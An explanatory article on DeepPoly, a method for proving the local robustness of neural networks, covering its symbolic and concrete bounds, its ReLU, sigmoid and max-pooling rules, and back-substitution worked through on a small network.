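# DeepPoly: how it verifies neural networks and why its cost grows with network width

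## Local robustness and what a verifier has to prove

DeepPoly is a method for proving that a neural network gives the same answer on every input in a small region around a given one. Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich published it in January 2019 in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. They were motivated by the fact that image classifiers can be brittle, sometimes giving different labels to two pictures that differ only in brightness or in a single pixel. People who want to use such a classifier in a car or a clinic would like a guarantee that this cannot happen around the inputs that matter. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to produce such guarantees.

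### Networks, regions and margins

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each number passed from one layer to the next is the value of a neuron. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, Wx + b, where training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every neuron in the previous layer. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, is also affine. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) writes a 2 × 2 filter moving over a 4 × 4 image as a matrix with 9 rows and 16 columns, where each row holds the filter's four weights and zeros elsewhere.

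The network applies an activation function between affine layers, most often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This step causes all the difficulty of verification. Without it, the network would be a single affine function, and we could compute its extreme values directly from the weights.

A network's width N is the number of neurons in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output), its depth L is the number of hidden layers, and d is the number of inputs. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. A network with L = 6 and N = 500 has 3,000 hidden neurons, and each affine layer between consecutive hidden layers has N² = 250,000 weights.

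A classifier has one output per class, and its label is the class with the largest output. Suppose the network f gives the image x the label y. The L∞ ball of radius ε around x contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Since every pixel can move independently of the others, this "ball" is really a box: pixel i ranges over the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Local robustness means that the network gives every image x′ in the ball the label y. For each other class j, define the margin as

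f(x′)_y − f(x′)_j.

The network is robust around x exactly when all these margins are positive for every x′ in the ball. With ten digits there are nine margins, and a verifier has to find a lower bound above zero for each.

This property covers only one image at a time and depends on the choice of region. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the example of a handwritten 7 with a small white dot added to the black background. The change looks tiny, but one pixel has gone from 0 to 1, so the L∞ distance is 1, and a ball around the original large enough to contain the altered image also contains the all-black and all-white images. Robustness also does not guarantee accuracy. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly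 robust but useless.

### Why testing does not settle the question

A verifier can't run the network on every image in the ball because there are too many. If each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10²³⁶, and real pixels take many more values. Gehr and colleagues considered an image of the digit 8 in which an adversary may brighten just 84 pixels that are already nearly white. With 64-bit numbers, they counted more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ variants.

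A better test is to search for a counterexample with a standard attack such as projected gradient descent. The attack starts from some image in the ball and computes which small change to the pixels would lower the margin fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. If it reaches an image with a negative margin, that image is a counterexample, and the network is not robust in that ball. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search may have got stuck or started in the wrong place.

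Even strong attacks can miss counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance. It then ran strong attacks on the regions around these counterexamples and counted as hidden only those that every attack missed. In 22 of the 26 networks, at least seven counterexamples remained hidden. These tend to lie very close to the boundary between two labels, so an attack has a very small target. Because the networks are artificial, the results don't show how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks, but a single miss is enough to show that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

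The benchmark is mainly useful for testing the verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every instance has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports "proved" on any instance most likely has a bug.

### Computing with enclosing sets

A proof has to cover all the images at once. The usual way to do this is abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for ordinary software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes one such analyzer, Astrée, which is used in industry to check aircraft control programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms. Gehr and colleagues brought the approach to neural networks with their analyzer AI2, and proved robustness properties of convolutional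 networks with 53,000 neurons.

The analysis tracks a whole set of images through the network instead of a single image. Exact sets quickly become too complicated to write down, so the analysis uses simpler shapes that enclose them. The family of permitted shapes is called the abstract domain. For each operation in the network, a rule called an abstract transformer takes a shape enclosing the possible inputs and produces a shape enclosing the possible outputs. The analysis starts with the L∞ ball, applies the transformers layer by layer, and ends with a shape that encloses every output the network can produce from the ball. If all margins are positive everywhere in that final shape, the network is robust.

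For this to be a proof, the transformer for a layer f must map any shape A to a shape that contains f(x) for every point x in A. The output shape may also contain other points. If every layer's transformer meets this condition, so does the whole chain, and therefore a property that holds throughout the final shape also holds for the network's real outputs. A verifier that never reports a false property as proved is called sound.

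A network may be robust even when the analysis fails to prove it. Suppose a network has two outputs, and the analysis encloses the first in [0.1, 0.2] and the second in [0.3, 0.4]. Every image in the ball then gets the second label. If the second interval were [0.15, 0.4], the two would overlap between 0.15 and 0.2, and the analysis could not determine whether the label changes. Some image in the ball might get the first label, or the overlap might consist entirely of points that the enclosures added and the network never produces. Albarghouthi calls this a one-sided check.

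A verifier that sometimes fails to prove a true property is incomplete. A complete verifier decides every query if it gets enough time. Such verifiers exist for feedforward ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time of every known method grows at least exponentially with network size. DeepPoly is sound and incomplete. The concern with such a method is how much larger its enclosures become than the true set.

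### What intervals lose

The simplest domain bounds each neuron's value with an interval. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight; the upper bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU applies max(0, x) to both ends. Computing these intervals takes little more computation than running the network twice.

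The problem occurs even in a network that computes −x from a single input x and then adds x to it. The output is always 0. But if x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1]. The intervals don't record how −x depends on x, so their sum covers impossible combinations such as x = 1 with −x = 0.

Singh, Laurel and colleagues work through a slightly larger case with input (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.3, so x₁ lies in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. Two neurons compute the sum and difference of the inputs, each result passes through a ReLU, and two outputs combine the ReLU values. At the original point, o₀ = 1.2 and o₁ = 0.4, so the label is class 0 and the margin to check is o₀ − o₁.

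| Neuron | Formula | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | [0.1, 1.3] | [0.1, 1.3] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | [−0.7, 0.5] | [−0.7, 0.5] |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | [0.1, 1.3] | [0.1, 1.3] |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| o₀ | x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.6, 1.8] |
| o₁ | 2x₅ − x₆ − 1 | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−0.8, 1.6] |
| margin | o₀ − o₁ | [−1.0, 3.6] | [0.2, 1.8] |

The network is robust on this region because the margin never drops below 0.2. The interval analysis proves only that the margin stays above −1.0, so it fails to verify robustness.

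Every interval up to x₆ is exact on its own, but the intervals ignore how the variables depend on each other. They allow x₃ = 1.3 together with x₄ = 0.5, but x₃ reaches 1.3 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.7, and then x₄ is −0.1. The upper bound of 2.3 for o₀ relies on an impossible pair like this. The subtraction in the last row adds much more error because it pairs the smallest o₀ with the largest o₁ as if they were independent.

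In this example, the proof succeeds if the formulas for o₀ and o₁ are substituted into the margin before any intervals are used. The margin becomes −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5, and the intervals for x₅ and x₆ then give a lower bound of −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2, which happens to be exact. The earlier analysis lost information when it replaced the two formulas with four numbers, the lower and upper bounds of o₀ and o₁. In a deep network the same replacement happens at every layer and the losses can accumulate, so correcting only the last step is usually not enough, and the analysis has to carry relations between neurons through the whole network.

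### Why general polyhedra are too expensive

Convex polyhedra can express such relations. A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and each inequality can involve any number of neurons. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the gain in precision with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, a symmetric kind of polyhedron, reduces this to seven, and a general polyhedron reduces it to five.

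The extra tightness can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the next neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and the task is to show that it never falls below −2. The smallest value on the four points is −1. The box also allows x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 3, which gives −3, so the box can't prove the bound. The polyhedron can, because one of its inequalities is x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, which rearranges to 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.

This generality requires more computation, though, and in neural networks ReLU causes the increase. ReLU(x) has two linear lower bounds, 0 and x, and the tightest convex enclosure needs both. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up k ReLU outputs with positive weights. A lower bound on that neuron in terms of the earlier layer can use either bound for each of the k terms, which gives 2ᵏ different inequalities. With a hundred terms, which is a narrow layer by current standards, there are about 10³⁰.

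A verifier can avoid writing these out by keeping the inequalities for each ReLU as they are, with every earlier neuron still in the list. The list then grows by only a few entries per neuron, but the bounds on a neuron no longer appear explicitly. Finding them requires solving two linear programs, which minimise and maximise the neuron's value subject to all the inequalities so far. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, but a network with 3,000 hidden neurons may need about 6,000 of them, and they grow from layer to layer.

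Three of DeepPoly's four authors had already worked on making polyhedra analysis faster. *Fast polyhedra abstract domain* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2017) sped up the analysis of ordinary programs, including Linux device drivers, by two to five orders of magnitude without losing precision. It splits the variables into groups that have no relations with one another and analyzes each group separately. The worst case is still exponential in both time and memory. The method would presumably help little with a fully connected layer, because each neuron is related to every neuron in the previous layer, which leaves little to split.

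Domains from program analysis that need less computation do not solve this problem either. Octagons, for instance, allow only inequalities between pairs of variables with coefficients of ±1. According to Singh, Laurel and colleagues, they are as imprecise as boxes on affine layers and take more computation. So in 2018 the available shapes either scaled but lost too much precision, or kept the relations between neurons but could not handle thousands of them. DeepPoly tried to compromise by keeping linear relations between neurons but fixing in advance how many each neuron may have.

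*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* was presented in January 2019 at POPL, a conference on programming languages. DeepPoly is available in the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, which ETH Zurich's SRI Lab develops and distributes under an Apache licence. For each correctly classified image, ERAN prints "Verified safe" if it has proved robustness, "Verified unsafe" if it has found a concrete counterexample, and "Failed" if it has done neither.

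## What DeepPoly records for each neuron

DeepPoly records two symbolic bounds and two concrete bounds for each neuron. A symbolic bound is a linear expression over earlier neurons, such as x₁ − x₂, while a concrete bound is a single number. The symbolic bounds preserve relations between neurons that intervals cannot express, and the concrete bounds give the ranges used in the ReLU rule.

Singh and colleagues first split every hidden neuron into two, one for the weighted sum and one for the ReLU output. They then number all neurons in the order in which the network computes them. For neuron xᵢ, DeepPoly stores

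pᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ qᵢ(x) and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are each a constant plus a weighted sum of x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁. Because they refer only to earlier neurons, replacing neurons by their bounds always ends at the inputs and never runs in a circle. For an input pixel, the symbolic bounds are simply the two ends of its interval.

In the example from the previous section, x₄ = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.7, 0.5] and x₆ = ReLU(x₄). DeepPoly stores x₁ − x₂ as both the lower and upper symbolic bounds of x₄, with −0.7 and 0.5 as its concrete bounds. For x₆, it stores the symbolic bounds 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.417x₄ + 0.292 (rounded) and the concrete bounds 0 and 0.5. The symbolic upper bound comes from the ReLU rule derived below.

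### The set and its invariant

These bounds describe a set S, which contains every assignment of values to the neurons that satisfies all the symbolic bounds:

S = {x : pᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ qᵢ(x) for every i}.

In the example, S excludes the pair x₃ = 1.3 and x₄ = 0.5 because no allowed x₁ and x₂ have that sum and difference. The interval analysis wrongly treated this pair as possible.

The concrete bounds do not appear in this definition. Instead, DeepPoly maintains the invariant that S lies inside the box formed by all the intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The ReLU rule can therefore use its input's lower and upper bounds, which hold for every point in S, without first solving an optimisation problem.

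Each rule adds the four bounds of one new neuron and leaves all earlier bounds unchanged. A correct rule must be sound and preserve the invariant.

For a neuron in an affine layer, xᵢ = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and DeepPoly uses the right-hand side as both the lower and the upper symbolic bound. This is exactly what the network computes, so any over-approximation in S comes from earlier steps. Finding the concrete bounds takes more work, because DeepPoly has to trace the expression back to the inputs by back-substitution.

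### Why there is only one bound per side

Keeping both of ReLU's lower bounds, 0 and its input, would make the description tighter, but it would bring back the exponential growth that makes general polyhedra too slow. The growth also compounds from layer to layer. Suppose x₃ and x₄ are both unstable (each may be negative or positive), and the next neuron is ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄) − 1. Substituting each ReLU's two lower bounds gives four for this neuron: −1, x₃ − 1, x₄ − 1 and x₃ + x₄ − 1. If this neuron is unstable too, its ReLU has five lower bounds, these four and 0, and a sum of two such ReLUs has 25.

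Negative weights increase the number of upper bounds in the same way, because a negative weight turns a lower bound into an upper one. DeepPoly keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron, so n neurons always have 2n symbolic bounds. For the fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, that makes about 13,600 inequalities, counting the inputs, the outputs and both halves of each hidden neuron. Many have hundreds of terms, but the number of inequalities doesn't depend on how many ways the bounds can combine.

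### The ReLU rule

Let y = ReLU(x), where x has concrete bounds l and u. There are three cases.

1. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. DeepPoly sets all four bounds of y to 0.
2. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the input unchanged. DeepPoly uses x as both symbolic bounds of y and copies l and u.
3. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single linear expression equals ReLU on the whole interval. DeepPoly uses

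λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

with λ equal to 0 or 1. The concrete bounds of y are λl and u.

Only the third case loses precision. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). We can check that it is valid separately for negative and non-negative x. If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, and the line is at least 0 because x ≥ l. If x ≥ 0, we need

x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l).

Cancelling xu leaves −xl ≤ −ul, and dividing by the positive number −l gives x ≤ u, which holds throughout the interval. No other straight upper bound is lower at any point in the interval, because any such line must be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u.

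Any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(x). When x is negative, λx ≤ 0 = ReLU(x), and when x is non-negative, λx ≤ x = ReLU(x).

### Choosing λ by area

DeepPoly picks the λ that leaves the smallest area between the two lines on the interval. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, a 2024 paper that uses the same ReLU bounds for networks on graphs, derives the choice from the formula for a trapezoid. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) takes the vertical gaps at the two ends of the interval as the parallel sides. At x = l the gap is −λl, and at x = u it is u − λu. The area is therefore

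½(u − l)(u − λ(u + l)).

The area is linear in λ, so its minimum on [0, 1] is at an endpoint. It is ½u(u − l) at λ = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) at λ = 1. DeepPoly therefore sets λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. If u = −l, every λ gives the same area, and using 0 is a convention.

| Input interval | Upper line | Area, λ = 0 | Area, λ = 1 | Lower line chosen | Concrete bounds of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
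| [−2, 2] | 0.5x + 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | [0, 2] |
| [−1, 3] | 0.75x + 0.75 | 6 | 2 | x | [−1, 3] |
| [−3, 1] | 0.25x + 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 0 | [0, 1] |

The line x is the better lower bound when the interval [l, u] is mostly positive, because ReLU then behaves mostly like x, and 0 is better when the interval is mostly negative. Keeping both lower lines would give a triangle with area −lu/2. DeepPoly keeps only one, which doubles the area from 2 to 4 for [−2, 2] but only raises it from 1.5 to 2 for [−1, 3].

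The concrete lower bound in the second row is −1, even though ReLU never outputs a negative number. The symbolic bound x ≤ y allows y = −1 when x = −1, so S contains points with y = −1. If the concrete lower bound were 0, these points would lie outside the box, which would violate the invariant.

Suppose the network applied a second ReLU, z = ReLU(y). If the stored lower bound of y were 0, the rule for non-negative inputs would apply and record z = y. For a point in S with y = −1, the correct value of z is 0, but the new set would exclude the point with y = −1 and z = 0. The real network never produces this point, so the error would not lead to a false conclusion here. But a rule is sound only if it holds for every point in the shape, so the layer-by-layer proof would fail.

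The difficulty depends on how one defines the set S. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) includes the concrete bounds in the definition, so 0 would be a valid concrete lower bound even with λ = 1. The set would then contain the full triangle, since y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x would both hold, but back-substitution would still use only one symbolic lower bound.

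### Why the smallest area may not give the best result

The area rule looks at one neuron and ignores what the network does with its output. Take x in [−1, 3] and y = ReLU(x), for which DeepPoly chooses λ = 1. Here are three possible outputs and the lower bounds that result from different values of λ:

| Output | True minimum | Bound, λ = 0 | Bound, λ = ½ | Bound, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
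| y − x | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2y − x | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

The area rule gives the exact answer only for y − x. For y alone, the line with three times the area would have been better. For 2y − x, which equals |x|, λ = ½ gives the exact minimum, but λ = 0 and λ = 1 do not. LeCates and Wu (2026) point out in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the best λ can also differ between the lower and upper bounds of the same output. Later verifiers therefore optimise λ for the bound they want to prove. DeepPoly instead computes λ directly from two numbers.

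DeepPoly loses some precision whatever the value of λ. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two outputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first output always exceeds the second by at least 0.5, but DeepPoly can only prove that the difference is at least −0.5.

The first ReLU's input lies in [0.5, 4.5], so the ReLU is stable and outputs x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 exactly. The second ReLU's input lies in [−2, 2], so DeepPoly replaces it with the upper line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Subtracting this line from the first output gives 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, which has a minimum of −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. At that point x₁ − x₂ = 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 but the upper line gives 1. This gap of 1 is the whole error, and changing the lower line would not remove it. Bringing the upper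 line down would require a narrower interval for x₁ − x₂.

### Sigmoid and tanh

DeepPoly also has rules for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, and for tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Both are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. Because each function g is increasing, its exact range on [l, u] is [g(l), g(u)], and DeepPoly uses g(l) and g(u) as the concrete bounds. If l = u, the output is the constant g(l).

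The symbolic bounds use the slope of the chord joining the ends of the curve, c = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l), and the smaller of the slopes of g at those ends, s = min(g′(l), g′(u)).

| Bound | Condition | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | l > 0 | g(l) + c(x − l) |
| Lower | l ≤ 0 | g(l) + s(x − l) |
| Upper | u ≤ 0 | g(u) + c(x − u) |
| Upper | u > 0 | g(u) + s(x − u) |

When l > 0, the curve is concave on the whole interval and lies above its chord, so the chord is a lower bound. When u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so the chord is an upper bound.

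The other two lines are valid bounds because g is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so its smallest slope on any interval is at one of the ends. That slope is s. A line that starts at g(l) and rises with slope s never climbs faster than the curve, so it stays below the curve. The upper line also has slope s and meets the curve at g(u). It stays above the curve because, going left from there, it never falls faster than the curve does. All these lines slope upwards, so the lower line never drops below g(l) and the upper line never rises above g(u), which preserves the invariant.

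For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], s is about 0.105, so the lower bound is 0.105x + 0.329 and the upper bound is 0.105x + 0.671. The gap between them is 0.342, which looks unnecessarily wide because parallel lines with slope 0.204 can enclose the same curve with a gap of only 0.055.

The tighter pair can still give a worse result. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the two pairs on a small network with two sigmoid neurons, whose inputs both range over [−2, 2]. With the tighter lines, the computed range for the margin was [−0.079, 6.073], so the proof failed. With the tangents at the two ends of the curve, it was [0.177, 5.817], which proves robustness. On this symmetric interval, those tangents are the lines DeepPoly's rule produces.

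The steeper lines follow the curve more closely, but they make the output bound vary more as the inputs move across their range. In this network the extra variation outweighs the smaller gap. Other weights could reverse the result, and Zhang and colleagues found that no existing way of choosing the lines was best on all 20 networks they tested. They also showed that finding the lines that give the tightest output bound is a non-convex optimisation problem over the whole network, which is hard to solve in practice. Several line segments per bound could follow the curve more closely, but Zhang and colleagues note that the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer, as it would with two lower bounds for ReLU.

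### Max pooling

A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of a group of earlier neurons. Image networks often use max-pooling to shrink a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. DeepPoly first checks whether one neuron xₖ has a concrete lower bound greater than the concrete upper bounds of all the others. If so, xₖ is always the largest, so the output equals xₖ and the rule is exact.

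Otherwise DeepPoly uses the neuron with the largest concrete lower bound as the symbolic lower bound. This is valid because a maximum is at least as large as each of its inputs. The symbolic upper bound is a constant, the largest concrete upper bound in the group. For three inputs in [1, 4], [2, 3] and [0, 2.5], DeepPoly records x₂ ≤ y ≤ 4, with concrete bounds 2 and 4.

The constant upper bound is the weak point because it ignores how the output depends on earlier neurons. In the example, the bound stays at 4 even when x₁ is 1. Singh, Sarita and colleagues use a rule that is slightly more precise, but only when the winner's lower bound equals another neuron's upper bound.

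### Checking the rules and adding new ones

Singh and colleagues proved by hand that all these rules are sound and preserve the invariant. Singh, Sarita and colleagues later automated the soundness check with ProveSound, a system that turns the condition into a formula and passes it to a solver. The check took about 1.5 seconds for ReLU with λ = 0, and a separate check proved the lower line valid for every λ in [0, 1]. Checking affine layers of up to 2,048 neurons took about 15 minutes, and checking max pooling over groups of up to ten took over three minutes. These limits apply only to the size of a layer or group, so the results hold for any number of layers. The researchers left out sigmoid and tanh because the solver's problem may be undecidable for them. The check covers only the mathematical rules, so an implementation can still contain mistakes.

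Adding an activation function to DeepPoly requires a new pair of lines and a proof that they enclose the function. HardSigmoid, for example, is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, used language models to generate rules for such functions and ProveSound to check them. For intervals that extend beyond both −3 and 3, one early candidate used the chord as both the lower and the upper bound. On [−4, 4] the chord is x/8 + 1/2, which is 0.875 at x = 3. HardSigmoid is 1 there, so the chord is not an upper bound. The solver rejected the rule and returned counterexamples. The system added these to the next prompt and repeated the process until a model generated a sound rule.

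Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory along, need planes as well as lines for their bounds. The most common kind, the LSTM, multiplies two varying quantities, as in σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid, and the graph of this product is a curved surface. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends DeepPoly to this case with a verifier called PROVER. It samples points on the surface and uses a linear program to find the closest plane below them. The plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, so PROVER lowers it by the largest amount by which it does. It finds the upper plane in the same way. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses both planes together, minimising a combination of the volume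 and the surface area of the solid between them. The closest planes for one operation may not give the best bound for the whole network, so both verifiers can also combine several candidate planes and adjust the mixture by gradient descent to raise the final margin.

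## Back-substitution, worked through on a small network

The ReLU rule needs numeric lower and upper bounds on its input, which is a weighted sum of earlier neurons. DeepPoly finds these bounds by back-substitution. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) call this step the main bottleneck of the analysis.

### The substitution step

Suppose we want a lower bound on xᵢ. The starting point is the affine expression that defines xᵢ, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer. Write the current expression as

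b(x) = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ.

If wⱼ is positive, the expression is smallest when xⱼ is small, so DeepPoly replaces xⱼ by its symbolic lower bound pⱼ. If wⱼ is negative, a large xⱼ makes the expression small, so DeepPoly uses the symbolic upper bound qⱼ. The new expression is

b′(x) = v + Σ (max(wⱼ, 0)·pⱼ(x) + min(wⱼ, 0)·qⱼ(x)).

For each j, at most one of the two terms is non-zero. DeepPoly multiplies out, adds up the coefficients of each remaining neuron, and applies the same formula again one layer further back. For an upper bound, the two symbolic bounds swap places:

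c′(x) = v + Σ (max(wⱼ, 0)·qⱼ(x) + min(wⱼ, 0)·pⱼ(x)).

The symbolic bounds of an input pixel are constants, so the last substitution leaves a single number. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a closed form for this step when the inputs lie in an L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀. If the expression over the inputs is a·x + c, its minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|aⱼ| and its maximum is a·x₀ + c + ε Σ|aⱼ|.

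### Why every step is sound

Singh and colleagues prove by induction that no substitution can push the lower bound above xᵢ. At any point x in the set S that DeepPoly's symbolic bounds describe, the first expression equals xᵢ because it is the formula the network uses. If an expression b satisfies b(x) ≤ xᵢ, then so does the expression b′ produced by the next substitution. For a positive wⱼ, pⱼ(x) ≤ xⱼ gives wⱼpⱼ(x) ≤ wⱼxⱼ. For a negative wⱼ, xⱼ ≤ qⱼ(x) gives wⱼqⱼ(x) ≤ wⱼxⱼ, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Adding these up gives b′(x) ≤ b(x) ≤ xᵢ. The argument for the upper bound is the same with the inequalities reversed.

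In a layered network, the final number is the exact minimum of xᵢ over S. We can construct a point of S where xᵢ equals this number by setting each input to the end of its interval that the last substitution used, then going forward through the network and setting each neuron to whichever symbolic bound replaced it. So no larger lower bound holds on all of S. If this bound is loose, it is because S contains points the network never produces.

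### The twelve-variable network

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. They split each hidden neuron into two variables, its weighted sum and its ReLU output, which makes twelve variables in total. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the task is to prove that the output x₁₁ always exceeds the output x₁₂. The table lists what DeepPoly stores at the end, alongside the true ranges.

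| Neuron | Formula | Symbolic bounds | Concrete bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | inputs | −1 and 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ (both) | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ (both) | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | 0 and 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | 0 and 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | x₅ + x₆ (both) | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
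| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | x₅ − x₆ (both) | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | ReLU(x₇) | x₇ (both) | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₀ | ReLU(x₈) | 0 and 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 (both) | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | x₁₀ (both) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

The first hidden layer needs almost no work, because x₃ and x₄ are already expressions over the inputs. Both range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable and are bounded by the lines listed in the table.

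The first real back-substitution is for x₇. Its upper bound develops as follows:

x₇ = x₅ + x₆
≤ (0.5x₃ + 1) + (0.5x₄ + 1) = 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2
= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2
≤ 3.

Adding the concrete upper bounds of x₅ and x₆ would give 2 + 2 = 4. Reaching 4 would require x₃ and x₄ to both be 2, which can't happen because x₃ = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, and then x₄ = 0. In back-substitution, x₂ cancels because it raises x₃ as much as it lowers x₄. The resulting bound of 3 is still 1 above the true maximum of 2.

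The lower bound of x₇ is simpler. Both coefficients are positive, so DeepPoly replaces x₅ and x₆ by 0 and gets 0. For x₈ = x₅ − x₆ the signs differ. The lower bound uses 0 for x₅ and the upper line for x₆, which gives

x₈ ≥ −0.5x₄ − 1 = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 ≥ −2,

while the upper bound uses the upper line for x₅ and 0 for x₆:

x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 2.

Now DeepPoly can apply the second layer of ReLUs. Since x₇ is never negative, its ReLU is stable and x₉ = x₇ exactly. The other input, x₈, ranges over [−2, 2], so x₁₀ gets the same pair of lines as x₅ and x₆. Each output then needs four substitutions to get back to the inputs:

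| Expression over | x₁₁, lower | x₁₁, upper | x₁₂, lower | x₁₂, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₉, x₁₀ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₁₀ | x₁₀ |
| x₇, x₈ | x₇ + 1 | x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2 | 0 | 0.5x₈ + 1 |
| x₅, x₆ | x₅ + x₆ + 1 | 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2 | 0 | 0.5x₅ − 0.5x₆ + 1 |
| x₃, x₄ | 1 | 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4 | 0 | 0.25x₃ + 1.5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 | 0 | 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5 |
| Result | 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 2 |

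The upper bound of x₁₁ shows why DeepPoly adds up coefficients before it chooses the next bounds. The neuron x₆ appears twice, with coefficient 1 through x₇ and −0.5 through 0.5x₈. The coefficients sum to 0.5, so DeepPoly uses the upper line of x₆ once, with that weight. If it bounded the two occurrences separately, it would use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other, as if x₆ could have two values at once.

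### The margin check

The outputs x₁₁ and x₁₂ have ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, and subtracting them shows only that x₁₁ − x₁₂ lies in [−1, 5.5], so the proof fails. The lower bound of −1 combines x₁₁ = 1, which requires x₁₀ = 0, with x₁₂ = 2, which requires x₁₀ = 2.

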